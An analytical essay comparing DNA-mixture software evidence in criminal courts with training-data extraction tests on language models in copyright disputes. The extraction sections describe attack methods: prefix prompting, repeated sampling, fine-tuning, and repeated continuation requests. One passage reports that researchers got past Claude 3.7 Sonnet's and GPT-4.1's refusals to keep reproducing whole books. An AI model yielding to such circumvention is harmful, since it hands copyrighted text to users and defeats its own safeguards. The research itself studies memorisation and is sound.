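*Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* (Thompson, 2023) examines a federal criminal case in which STRmix and TrueAllele were both used to analyze the same item, which held little DNA. STRmix reported a likelihood ratio of 24 in favor of the defendant not being a contributor. TrueAllele reported a ratio between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the reference population. Both results favored exclusion, but the ratios differed by a factor of at least 50,000.

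Thompson compared the results locus by locus and traced the gap to several subtle differences. The programs used different modeling parameters, set different cutoffs for counting a peak, and estimated the contributors' shares of the DNA differently. TrueAllele also used an ad hoc procedure to assign likelihood ratios at some loci.

Both developers attributed the gap to the inputs. Cybergenetics explains in *TrueAllele® Featured On Dateline Episode in Bucket Hat Case* that TrueAllele can use all the peak data, whereas STRmix applies a height threshold. Cybergenetics adds in a poster that STRmix produced more exclusionary results when given more of the data. Kalafut, Curran, Buckleton and colleagues (2023) likewise argue in their reply, *Comments arising from WJ Thompson*, that the outputs become more similar when the inputs do.

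That is a good answer to any suggestion that one program malfunctioned. But someone still has to choose the threshold in each case, and here the choice helped determine whether the evidence in the defendant's favor was weak or very strong. A validation study that used one threshold therefore gives poor support to a result obtained with another.

In a larger study that Butler and colleagues describe, Greenspoon and co-workers compared TrueAllele and STRmix 152 times on mixtures of known composition. The programs' likelihood ratios differed by a factor of 10,000 or more in 26 percent of the comparisons, but the difference was large enough to affect the conclusion in only 9 percent of all comparisons. The programs reached opposite results on one four-person mixture with a degraded minor contributor, with TrueAllele's ratio below one in 10 million and STRmix's above 1 million.

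### *United States v. Gissantaner*

Police in Michigan found a pistol in a chest belonging to the roommate of Daniel Gissantaner, who could not legally possess a gun because he was a convicted felon. The pistol had DNA from three people on it. STRmix estimated that one of them had supplied 7 percent of the DNA, or eight or nine cells, which was far below PCAST's 20 percent threshold. It calculated that the DNA results were 49 million times as likely if Gissantaner was a contributor as if he was not.

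The trial judge excluded the evidence. She asked whether anyone had adequately tested STRmix independently of its developer, and, as Duke Law (2020) recounts, she focused on the state police laboratory's failure to validate it for a sample this complex. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit reversed her. The argument of Judge Sutton (2021), in *United States v. Gissantaner*, runs roughly as follows:

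1. Rule 702 requires a reliable method, not a perfect one, and scientists can test STRmix on mixtures whose contributors they know.
2. Peer review supplies independence even when developers write the studies. More than 50 peer-reviewed articles had addressed STRmix, and people unconnected with its development had carried out at least two of the studies.
3. The program seldom implicates the wrong person. In a study of 300,000 known non-contributors, it did so about 1 percent of the time, mostly with low ratios.
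4. Forensic scientists generally accept STRmix, which more than 45 American laboratories used, including the FBI's.
5. The Michigan laboratory applied it reliably, since its tests had included minor contributors with as little as 3.2 percent of the DNA.
6. Any remaining doubts about the tests are matters for cross-examination, so the jury may hear the evidence.

The defense of developer authorship relies mostly on the claim about peer review, which is its weakest claim. Reviewers can spot a bad design or an unsupported conclusion in a manuscript, but they do not ordinarily rerun the software and cannot know about tests that the developer left out. Sutton quoted Kozinski's remark that publication shows research meets "at least the minimal criteria of good science", which is modest support for a ratio of 49 million.

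Sutton also thought the trial judge had exaggerated the risk of self-interest. He noted that Buckleton was a civil servant and said that even a profit motive would not count against the program, citing COVID-19 vaccines as good science from private companies. But vaccine makers had to submit their trial data to regulators, so the example also supports outside scrutiny. Sutton did question the independence of Dan Krane, a court-appointed expert who considered STRmix reliable in general but not in this case. Krane was president of the firm that employed Gissantaner's own expert, and Sutton held that the judge should not have treated him as independent. A court-appointed expert has a duty of neutrality that a study's author lacks, but a stake in the outcome may affect the judgment of either.

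The 1 percent error rate covers every ratio that pointed toward inclusion. The rate for ratios as high as 49 million should be much lower, but a study of 300,000 people cannot show how low. Even if none of them had scored that high, the upper 95 percent confidence bound on the rate would be about 1 in 100,000. Afroze, in *Governing Algorithmic Evidence* (2026), also objects that the court did not require separate error rates by mixture complexity or number of contributors.

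Those rates would have been especially useful here. The laboratory said it had tested mixtures like Gissantaner's, but the data it produced did not include the likelihood ratios or false-positive rates from those tests. Sutton noted that the trial judge had declined the government's offer of more data, and held that the defense could raise any remaining gaps at trial. Since the 2023 amendment to Rule 702, it is harder to defend treating such gaps as a question of weight rather than admissibility.

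He also found it puzzling that critics would trust STRmix's estimate of 7 percent but distrust its ratio for a contributor that small. This point is weaker than it looks, because the software could correctly identify a contributor as small and still calculate an inaccurate ratio for that contributor.

### *State v. Pickett*

In April 2017, two men fired into a crowd in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Police arrested Corey Pickett and another man nearby. Some of the DNA samples from the guns and a ski mask were unsuitable for traditional analysis, so prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics. Its TrueAllele software identified Pickett as a source of DNA on a revolver and the mask, but did not identify his codefendant on any of the items.

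New Jersey judges still applied the general acceptance test in criminal cases. Perlin testified for two days in support of TrueAllele. Before cross-examining him, the defense asked for its source code, the instructions that programmers write and read. Cybergenetics offered to let the defense inspect the code under supervision and take only handwritten notes, with an automatic $1 million penalty for any breach of confidentiality. Perlin estimated that someone reading ten lines an hour would need about eight and a half years to read all 170,000 lines.

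The trial judge denied the request, and an appeals court reversed that decision. The reasoning in the New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021) was roughly this:

1. A program is reliable only if its method is valid and its code correctly carries out that method.
2. Test mixtures cannot fully verify the code, because a likelihood ratio has no true value to compare it with.
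3. Reviewers had found errors in similar programs after laboratories had validated them and used them in prosecutions.
4. The studies of TrueAllele were not truly independent. Only seven of the 36 had appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Perlin was an author of six of those and gave professional guidance on the other.
5. Earlier decisions admitting TrueAllele relied largely on those studies and on Perlin's testimony, so the number of decisions added little support.
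6. A protective order could keep the code away from competitors.

The court concluded that a defendant who shows a particular need for the code must have access to it, along with development records such as bug reports and change logs, and that Pickett had shown such a need. It sent the case back, leaving the trial judge to decide whether TrueAllele was reliable after the defense had examined the code.

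New York City's medical examiner developed the Forensic Statistical Tool and used it in thousands of prosecutions. Outside reviewers found that its code dropped some loci from the calculation under certain conditions, which neither the publications about the program nor its validation materials disclosed. The validation studies may therefore have described a different calculation from the one in use. Upturn, a nonprofit that filed a brief in *Pickett*, raised a similar concern about TrueAllele, since the version used in Pickett's case was newer than every validation study the prosecution cited.

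The STRmix example is less persuasive. The court wrote that a coding error had produced false results in 60 cases, but it acknowledged that testing, rather than code review, had first revealed errors in the program. It also cited a news report that the original and corrected ratios appeared to be the same. STRmix's developers (2021) complained that several of the briefs had misdescribed their program.

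The judges were right that tests cannot prove code correct for every possible input. Two computer scientists told them that TrueAllele could handle the tested samples properly and still fail on others. But tests on known mixtures can expose a serious error even if no one finds the faulty line of code. The disagreement in Thompson's case arose from choices about data and modeling, so perfect code would not have removed it.

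The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. Sutton decided whether a jury could hear a result, while the New Jersey judges decided what the defense could examine before any ruling on admissibility. Gissantaner's lawyers had not complained on appeal about their access to STRmix's source code, so Sutton did not have to consider whether to admit the evidence if the defense lacked that access.

### Substitutes for independent testing

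In March 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the admission of TrueAllele evidence against Hunter Anderson. Police in Pennsylvania had found a gun in his bag, and TrueAllele calculated a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion in favor of his DNA being on the gun. The government presented 42 validation studies. Eight were peer-reviewed, and the government's expert, Cybergenetics founder Perlin, had helped write seven of those. Judge Bove (2026), in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, called this "of little consequence" because anonymous independent scientists had reviewed the work. The court also refused access to the source code.

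Bove acknowledged that NIST's final review still found too little public data for an independent assessment, but replied that such external review had never been decisive under *Daubert*. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit had relied on the review's draft when it ruled that a trial judge's failure to hold a hearing on STRmix was not harmless error. Its decision set no precedent, and Bove found it unpersuasive.

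The disclosures in *Anderson* support the ruling better than the peer review does. The defense received TrueAllele's algorithm, a log of changes to its code, access to a computer running the program, and about 27,000 other DNA profiles to test it on. Cybergenetics had also run five unaffiliated programs on the evidence and obtained similar ratios. The company ran those comparisons itself, but it ran them on the mixture in dispute, and the defense had the results. One of Anderson's experts had viewed the source code under a protective order in another case, and identified no specific fault at the hearing.

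The court was less careful about the error rate. A 2014 study by Perlin and Virginia's forensic laboratory had measured a false-positive rate of 1 in 20,000. For Anderson's much higher ratio, the government's expert estimated an error rate of about 1 in 146 trillion. No study can be large enough to measure an error rate that low, so the figure depends on extrapolation. It also probably doesn't account for analysts assuming the wrong number of contributors or entering the wrong data.

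A developer may test mostly the mixtures its program handles well, leave failures unpublished, or miss a mistake because everyone on the team shares the same assumption. An independent team is less likely to do these things, but peer reviewers and laboratories that use the program can sometimes catch them too. Peer reviewers see only what the developer submits, but a laboratory can choose its own samples, run its own copy and find failures that the developer never reported.

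User laboratories have a stake in the software too, however. They have paid for it, trained staff on it and perhaps used it to help convict people. The New Jersey judges pointed out that law enforcement agencies share the developer's interest in the program's survival. Agreement between laboratories can also be weaker evidence than it appears. In one study that Butler and colleagues describe, three laboratories ran the same program on 265 mixtures, and more than 92 percent of the likelihood ratios agreed to within a factor of ten. But the laboratories used identical input files and assumed the same number of contributors, so the agreement mainly shows that the program is repeatable. The study's published results for each laboratory are more useful, because they include 56,857 ratios for known non-contributors, which anyone can use to check for false matches.

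Disclosure can therefore provide much of the assurance that independence would, if it includes individual results and a way to run new tests. Riman, Iyer and Vallone (2021), in *Examining performance and likelihood ratios for two likelihood ratio systems*, ran STRmix and the open-source program EuroForMix on a public set of known mixtures and listed cases in which a program gave a true contributor a likelihood ratio pointing toward exclusion. A developer could publish the same kind of list about its own program, and critics could check it. When a developer publishes only summaries, readers have to trust its choice of samples and its account of the failures, so it matters a great deal who ran the study.

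## Extraction experiments: measured memorization depends on the test

Memorization tests resemble tests of DNA-mixture software, which researchers run on samples whose contributors they know. The tester takes a text that was, or probably was, in a model's training data and tries to make the model reproduce it. If the model does, the text must have been stored in it in some form, so a court in a copyright suit might treat the output, or even the model itself, as a copy. Developers run these tests too, and Google and Meta have reported extraction rates when releasing their Gemini and Llama models. The rate depends heavily on how the tester prompts the model, how many answers the tester collects, what counts as a match and which works are in the sample.

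### One answer or many

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published the first extraction experiment on a large language model in 2021, and their later work helped establish the standard test, discoverable extraction. The tester takes 100 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes) from a training text and gives the model the first 50 as a prompt. The passage counts as extracted if the model then produces the other 50 exactly (about 37 words). Testers usually make the model choose the most likely token at every step. The same prompt then always gets the same answer, so one attempt is enough to classify a passage as extracted or not.

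This test takes little computation, but it can miss text that users would see. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia 12B, an openly released model. The model's most likely tokens matched a training passage for 36 tokens. The correct 37th token was only the second most likely, so the output diverged and the test did not count the passage as memorized. When the model chose its tokens partly at random, as chatbots usually do, it had a 16.2 percent chance of producing the whole passage.

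Hayes and colleagues therefore proposed probabilistic extraction, which measures the chance p that one attempt yields the passage. A researcher who can see the model's probabilities can feed in the whole passage once and multiply together the probabilities the model gave to the 50 correct tokens. This gives p without generating thousands of answers. The chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

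Suppose p is 1 percent. A tester who tries once will fail to extract the passage 99 times out of 100, and will usually conclude that the model has not memorized it. As in the earlier chatbot example, 100 tries raise the chance of extracting it at least once to 63 percent, and 300 tries raise it to 95 percent. The formula fits this test better than a chatbot user's varied requests, because the prompt and settings stay the same and each answer is generated independently. Hayes and colleagues generated 1,000 answers for each of 250 passages, and the results matched the formula.

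A p of 1 percent for a 50-token passage is too high to be luck, because the model must give the correct token a probability of about 91 percent, on average, fifty times in a row. To measure how high p gets by chance, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on books published after its training data ended. One was the 2025 novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, every passage in it had a p below one in a quadrillion, so a p of 1 percent is more than ten trillion times higher.

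The number of attempts also changes the overall rate. Hayes and colleagues tested Pythia 2.8B on 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which was in its training data. The model reproduced 1.3 percent of them when limited to its likeliest answer, but 9.04 percent were extractable with enough attempts. However, a user would need more than 17 attempts at each email before the share they had at least an even chance of extracting approached 1.3 percent. The rate in a developer's release report may therefore understate what a determined user could extract and overstate what an ordinary user would come across.

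The choice of test can reverse a comparison between models. Pythia 1B had a higher extraction rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a similar model, when each gave one answer. With repeated sampling, GPT-Neo had the higher rate at every number of attempts.

### Which books, and which version of the model

Most published rates are averages over randomly chosen passages, but a copyright suit is about particular works. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models with publicly available weights on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers used for training. They started a new 100-token passage about every ten characters and computed p for each. A book's coverage is the share of its text in at least one continuation with p above some threshold.

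The results for two books show how much measured memorization can vary. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, who has sued Meta.

| Model | Book | Coverage at p ≥ 1% | Coverage at p ≥ 10% | Coverage at p ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
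| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

Llama 3.1 70B had an extraction rate of only about 0.6 percent across random passages from Books3, yet it had memorized essentially all of George Orwell's *1984*. A developer could truthfully report the low average to an author whose whole book the model had memorized. But a plaintiff cannot use memorization of *Harry Potter* to show that the model memorized *Sandman Slim*. Most of the 200 books that Cooper and colleagues tested had coverage below 2 percent in Llama 3.1 70B, even at a threshold of 0.1 percent. They chose half of those books deliberately, including popular titles and plaintiffs' works, so the sample does not show how common heavy memorization is in Books3 as a whole.

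Results do not carry over well between models either. Meta trained all the Llama models in the study on Books3, but the newer ones usually memorized more of a given book than older ones of similar size. Coverage of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* was about 49 percent for Llama 3.1 70B, compared with about 4 percent for DeepSeek V1 67B and 6 percent for Qwen 2.5 72B, two Chinese models of similar size.

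Measured memorization also depends on prompt length. Llama 3.1 70B had coverage of about 12.5 percent for Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50-token prompts and nearly 80 percent with 800-token prompts. For *Great Big Beautiful Life*, which the model had never seen, coverage stayed at zero at every prompt length, apart from the copyright notice. This suggests that the increase for *Beloved* did not occur simply because a longer excerpt makes the next lines easier to guess.

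Cooper and colleagues also ran the opposite check, testing a known book on a model whose developer had not trained it on whole copyrighted books. The model, Phi 4, reproduced only four small areas of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, all of them widely copied quotations, such as verses from the King James Bible and a line from Barack Obama's 2004 convention speech. Phi 4 had probably memorized those from other sources, so even a real extraction does not always identify the source that the developer used.

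A few books can be extracted with a very short prompt. Starting from "Mr. and Mrs. D", Llama 3.1 70B generated a nearly exact copy of the first *Harry Potter* book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. After that opening, the researchers' software supplied only the chapter headings, which it added when the model would otherwise have stopped. The researchers describe this as an extreme case.

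### How long and how exact a match must be

A test that requires an exact match doesn't count a passage as memorized if a single word or punctuation mark differs. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) examines a passage from *The Great Gatsby* that Llama 1 13B reproduced verbatim 14.3 percent of the time. Counting two slightly different versions as well raised the figure to 35.8 percent. In a larger test on Wikipedia, counting near-exact matches raised the share of extractable passages from 1.42 to 2.57 percent for OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data.

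Near-exact matches are harder to measure, because there are too many possible variants to compute the probability of each. Generating answers and checking for matches requires about 300 attempts for a 95 percent chance of detecting a passage with a p of 1 percent, and about 100,000 to estimate a p of 0.1 percent reliably. The researchers' search method takes about as much computation as 20 attempts, but it gives only a lower bound.

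Accepting shorter matches is riskier than accepting inexact ones, because the model may have guessed a common phrase. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, compared 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in OLMo 2's training data with 5,000 from entries dated after the training cutoff. When the model had to supply only the next ten tokens, it did so for 7.54 percent of the training passages, but also for 1.84 percent of the newer passages, which it could not have memorized. About 24 percent of the apparent extractions could therefore be guesses.

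With 50 tokens, the rate fell to 0.74 percent for training passages and was close to zero for newer passages. The one match among the newer passages was text that the model had seen elsewhere. The ten-token test gives a rate ten times as high, but a much larger share of its matches may not be memorization.

The comparison with unseen text can also set the threshold for a match. Suppose a tester wants to mistake no more than one in 1,000 unseen passages for memorized ones. The tester computes p for 5,000 unseen passages, takes the fifth-highest value as the cutoff, and claims memorization only for passages that score higher. This gives the test a known false-positive rate, one of the Daubert factors. At that rate, the 50-token test identified 2.64 percent of passages as memorized and the ten-token test 1.06 percent, after subtracting the expected false positives.

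The guarantee holds only if the unseen passages resemble the others in genre, format and length, and really are unseen. The researchers compared *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a 2025 novel, but had to remove the lines it repeatedly quotes from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". Sometimes no close match exists, as with Arthur Conan Doyle's Sherlock Holmes stories, and a tester would have to use other mysteries and make a more cautious claim.

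### Prompts that contain the answer

A chatbot can repeat a sentence from its prompt whether or not it memorized that sentence in training. When the researchers asked a chat version of OLMo 2 to repeat 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 that were not in its training data, it succeeded equally often with both. A prompt can also give away the answer in less obvious ways, which is the central issue in a dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*.

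*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports tests of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 on 81 books. The researchers trained the models further on other books, then prompted each model with plot summaries of short excerpts and collected 100 answers per excerpt. They pooled the answers and mainly measured the share of a book's words that appeared in matching runs of at least five words. The highest results were 85 to 90 percent.

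Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that this measure is invalid. Five-word matches are far shorter than the usual minimum of about 37 words, and the summaries in the prompts supplied names, events and their order. If a summary mentions Frodo, his companion Sam and a trip down to the marsh, a capable model may write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" without having memorized the line. The study's researchers deleted five-word runs that also appeared in the prompt, but that step would not remove this sentence. For 24 of the 243 book-model pairs, the study reported coverage of 20 to 51 percent even though no answer contained a match longer than 20 words from its own excerpt.

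In one of the study's controls, the researchers trained the models on synthetic stories instead of real books, and coverage fell. But GPT-4o still scored 19.4 percent on *The Handmaid's Tale*, a result the study called "near-zero extraction." Cooper wanted a control that ran the whole procedure on books published after the models' training, which would have shown how much coverage a model can achieve by guessing and rearranging. Without it, the 85 to 90 percent figure is very hard to interpret.

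This does not show that the models had memorized little. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, of up to about 460 words, are real extractions, and considers it plausible that further training can reveal large amounts of memorized text. Cooper objects to the headline figure and to the claim that the output could replace a book. The matches came from more than 24,000 books' worth of generated text, and nobody could put them in order without a copy of the original. Cooper estimates that the answers from GPT-4o alone cost about $11,500. Cooper published the critique because prospective plaintiffs had asked about citing the study in court.

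### Four commercial systems

Companies that sell access to a model usually do not reveal its probabilities, so outsiders have to judge memorization from the whole system's answers. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues extracted training data from ChatGPT, including one verbatim string of slightly more than 4,000 characters. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to extract whole books from four systems, as reported in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026).

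They gave each system a few words from the start of a book and then repeatedly asked it to continue, without supplying any more of the text. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that closely matched the book and came in the right order. These are the results for the first *Harry Potter* book, with the cost of the requests to continue:

| System | Share of book recovered | Longest matching passage | Cost |
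|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Ahmed and colleagues warn against reading the table as a ranking. Each figure comes from a single run, and they adjusted the settings separately for each system to extract as much text as they could. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first request, while the other two did so only after the researchers had worked around their refusals. The researchers also recovered an unusually large share of *Harry Potter*. Across the eleven copyrighted books in the study, most experiments recovered 10 percent or less, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced nearly all of *1984*.

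The 4.0 percent figure for GPT-4.1 is the easiest to misread, because it measures only how much of the book the researchers extracted before the system refused to continue, which it did after the first chapter. Even that was about 3,200 words. When they started again from the first sentence of each chapter and retried after refusals, they recovered more text from the same system. The low figure is some evidence that the product's safeguards work, but poor evidence that the model had memorized little.

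The measure also leaves out copying that is not word for word. GPT-4.1 scored zero on *A Game of Thrones*, but its answers used the book's characters and followed its plot. Copyright law can cover such copying, so a score of zero does not rule out infringement.

As a control, the researchers tried *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel published in July 2025, after all four systems' training cutoffs. None of the systems could continue its opening or that of *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel in Books3 that the developers may well have used. The test gave the same result for a book the models could not have memorized and one they might have.

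### What a failed extraction leaves open

A successful extraction proves that the model memorized the passage if proper controls rule out chance and the prompt as explanations for the match, but it doesn't show whether the model memorized the rest of the book. A failed extraction shows only that the particular test didn't extract the passage. The model may have memorized it but need a longer prompt, more attempts or a different way of choosing tokens, or a filter may have blocked the answer.

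That limit is often weak. If 100 attempts with one prompt all fail, p could still be as high as 3 percent, the same bound as for a forensic study with no errors in 100 tests. Even that bound applies only to that prompt and those settings. If p is 0.1 percent, 100 attempts will all fail to produce the passage about 90 percent of the time. But if a million users entered the same prompt, about 1,000 would receive the passage.

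The best objection to using extraction experiments as evidence about ordinary use is that few users are likely to type in 50 tokens of a novel. Cooper and colleagues write that "there are easier and more effective ways to pirate a book." Their results bear more directly on whether a model contains a copy of a work than on how often it outputs one. A sample of users' chat logs would be better evidence of how often that happens.

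The two quantities can differ widely. In their 2026 work on matched comparisons, Cooper and colleagues set a cutoff for *The Da Vinci Code* using a later book by the same author. By that standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5 percent of the novel, but only 12.3 percent of the novel was in passages that a tester could expect to extract word for word within 100,000 attempts each. At the highest cutoff they used for any book, a probability of 10⁻²¹ per attempt, a tester making a thousand attempts per second would need nearly seven times the age of the universe to have a 95 percent chance of success. A plaintiff could accurately cite the 68.5 percent figure for *The Da Vinci Code*, and a developer could accurately cite the 12.3 percent figure.

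Most of this evidence comes from one overlapping group of researchers. Cooper wrote or co-wrote all of the recent studies except *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, and worked for Microsoft until December 2025. Mark Lemley, a law professor and frequent co-author, has represented AI companies in copyright litigation. The group's findings have weakened both sides' arguments. The researchers published their code and their results for each of the 200 books, so outsiders can repeat the tests on the open models. The tests on commercial models are harder to repeat because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat interface by late November 2025.

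A developer that wants a court to rely on a failed extraction could make the result much more informative by adding a positive control. It would run the same test, with the same prompts and number of attempts, on text the model has almost certainly memorized, such as a famous passage from the Bible. If that extraction failed too, the failure to extract a plaintiff's novel would be very weak evidence that the model had not memorized it.

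## Kadrey, Munich and Mosaic: how courts have read memorization tests

In June 2025, a mostly unsuccessful attempt to extract text from Llama helped Meta defeat a copyright claim by thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey and Sarah Silverman. They had sued Meta for downloading their books from pirate libraries and training Llama on them. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that this copying was fair use, the main American defense for copying without permission. The ruling did not resolve a separate claim that Meta had also distributed the books while downloading them.

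### What the experts in *Kadrey* tested

Meta had given Llama further training, which it calls "mitigations," to stop it from memorizing and outputting certain text, including copyrighted material. Meta's expert tested the mitigations with prompts designed to make a model regurgitate, and could not get any Llama model to produce more than 50 tokens from the plaintiffs' books. The plaintiffs' expert got 50 tokens from the model most prone to regurgitation in 60 percent of her tests, but she testified that Llama could not reproduce "any significant percentage" of the books. Chhabria concluded that the mitigations appeared to have worked.

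Chhabria's opinion leaves out most of what another researcher would need to interpret these results. He did not name the model that regurgitated most, identify the books or prompts, or state how many attempts the experts made or how exact a match had to be. He also treated tokens as words. Fifty tokens are about 37 words, so the plaintiffs' expert extracted even less than Chhabria's phrase "50 words" suggests.

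Both experts reported a maximum of 50 tokens, which is also the length of the continuation in the standard extraction test. That may be a coincidence, but if they requested only 50 tokens, no result could have been higher, and the maximum reflects the test's limit more than how much Llama memorized. A tester can rule this out by letting the model continue after each success until its output differs from the book.

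To a researcher, the 50 tokens are good evidence that Llama memorized parts of the books, provided the match was exact and the prompts did not give the text away. But Judge Chhabria was asking whether anyone could use Llama in place of a book, and 50 tokens replace almost none of a book.

### How the finding affected fair use

American judges weigh four factors in deciding fair use: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the copied work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. The defendant has the burden of proof. Chhabria relied on the extraction results in discussing three of these factors. The other factor, the nature of the work, favored the authors because their books are highly creative, but he gave it little weight.

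On the purpose of Meta's use, the authors argued that Llama merely repackaged their books, since it could imitate their styles. Chhabria answered that even adversarial prompts had not produced more than 50 words of any book, and that copyright does not protect style. On the amount used, he thought it mattered little that Meta had copied every book in full, since Llama would not pass on any meaningful part of the text to users.

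The finding mattered most to the question of market effect, which courts usually treat as the most important factor. A model that recited novels would give readers a free substitute for them. Chhabria compared Llama with Google's book search, which a federal appeals court approved in 2015 even though its scattered snippets could add up to as much as 16 percent of a book. He also used the finding to distinguish a 2024 decision against the Internet Archive. The judges in that case inferred market harm without sales figures because users could download whole books. Llama's users could not get whole books from the model, so the authors needed actual evidence of harm.

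Meta did not dispute that it had reproduced the books, so Chhabria decided only whether fair use excused the copying, not whether Llama itself contains copies. The ruling is therefore weak authority for a developer that wants to prove its model contains no copies of the works it was trained on.

### Why the judge stressed the record

Chhabria thought market dilution was a much better argument, but the plaintiffs barely made it. Under this theory, a model trained on books can help people produce huge numbers of competing books, which may take sales from the originals even if they copy no sentences. The plaintiffs had not mentioned the theory in their complaint or in their own motion for judgment. Meta's expert found that the release of Llama 3 had no discernible effect on sales of the plaintiffs' books, at least shortly afterwards.

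That study could not show that Llama would never harm sales, and Meta had the burden of proof. But the plaintiffs offered no data of their own, so Chhabria decided the factor for Meta. He acknowledged that his conclusion "may be in significant tension with reality." He also emphasized that the ruling bound only the thirteen authors who sued, because the case was not a class action, and that it did not establish that training on copyrighted books is lawful.

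These warnings are mostly about dilution. Chhabria had no such doubts about regurgitation, and called the authors' argument a clear loser. His confidence is understandable, because the authors' own expert had every reason to find more regurgitation than Meta's expert did, yet found about the same maximum. That is stronger corroboration than most developers get, but it would be weaker if both experts had used a test that could not measure regurgitation beyond 50 tokens.

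Meta and the U.S. Copyright Office have both described the result more broadly than the evidence allows. Before the ruling, Meta's *Reply in Support of Its Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) called Llama a technology that "indisputably does not reproduce their expression," but a model that outputs 50 tokens of a novel verbatim does reproduce some of it. The Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, a summary in its index of fair use cases, says the judge noted that "Llama did not regurgitate any works." It omits that one expert succeeded in 60 percent of her tests. The plaintiffs have asked Chhabria for permission to appeal, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

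### Independent tests of the same models

Cooper and colleagues first posted the results of their experiments on Llama in May 2025. By then Chhabria had held his hearing, and the evidence was closed. One of the researchers, Mark Lemley, had represented Meta in the case until that January.

Their results for *Sandman Slim* fit the ruling well. They measured 0.38 percent coverage for Llama 3.1 70B at the 1 percent threshold, which in a novel of 100,000 words would be about 380 words, or roughly ten passages of the standard length. A reader could not get the book from those passages, and the total is far below Google's 16 percent.

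The 60 percent result from the plaintiffs' expert is harder to reconcile with these figures. Passages the model would reproduce at least half the time covered only 0.12 percent of *Sandman Slim*. If she had tested random passages from books like this one, nearly all of the tests should have failed. She may have chosen passages she expected the model to know, or counted a test as successful if any of many attempts worked. Other plaintiffs' books may also be more heavily memorized, but the percentage alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

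The independent results conflict more directly with the idea that Meta's mitigations stopped Llama from memorizing books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized most of the first *Harry Potter* novel, far more than Llama 1 65B had. But Meta releases its recent models in two forms, a base version and a version trained further for chat. The further training doesn't change the base version, which anyone can also download. The mitigations may have worked in whichever version Meta's expert tested without changing the other. A court that relies on such a test needs to know which version was tested and whether the developer also distributes an untested one.

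J. K. Rowling was not a plaintiff, so Chhabria's finding, which concerned only the plaintiffs' books, would not bind her if she sued. His comparison with Google's snippets might well favor her. The appeals court in the Google case had said that a tool revealing 16 percent of a book in one coherent block would raise "a very different question," and Llama 3.1 70B can generate almost the entire novel in order. Meta could still argue that few people would use Llama this way.

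### Munich: output as proof of storage

The Regional Court in Munich had to decide the question that Chhabria left open. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, among them Kristina Bach's "Atemlos." When users asked for the lyrics with simple prompts, ChatGPT produced them largely word for word. OpenAI answered that its models do not store particular texts, and that their parameters only reflect what they have learned from the training data as a whole. It also argued that users are responsible for the output because they write the prompts.

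In November 2025 the court ruled mostly for GEMA. It found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics, because the lyrics had been in the training data, the output matched them, and they were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. It held that this was a reproduction under European copyright law, which covers copies "in any manner or form," even though the parameters are only numbers and retrieving the words requires a computer. The European exception for text and data mining did not protect OpenAI, because keeping whole lyrics in a model goes beyond analyzing them.

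This inference is sound for those nine songs. A request that names a song does not contain its verses, so it avoids the main flaw in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, and a model cannot guess several verses. The tester does have to make sure the chatbot is not looking up the lyrics online, since an answer from a web search would not be evidence of what the model's parameters contain. GEMA did not need to measure how often ChatGPT produced the lyrics, because producing them once in a well-controlled test is enough to prove storage.

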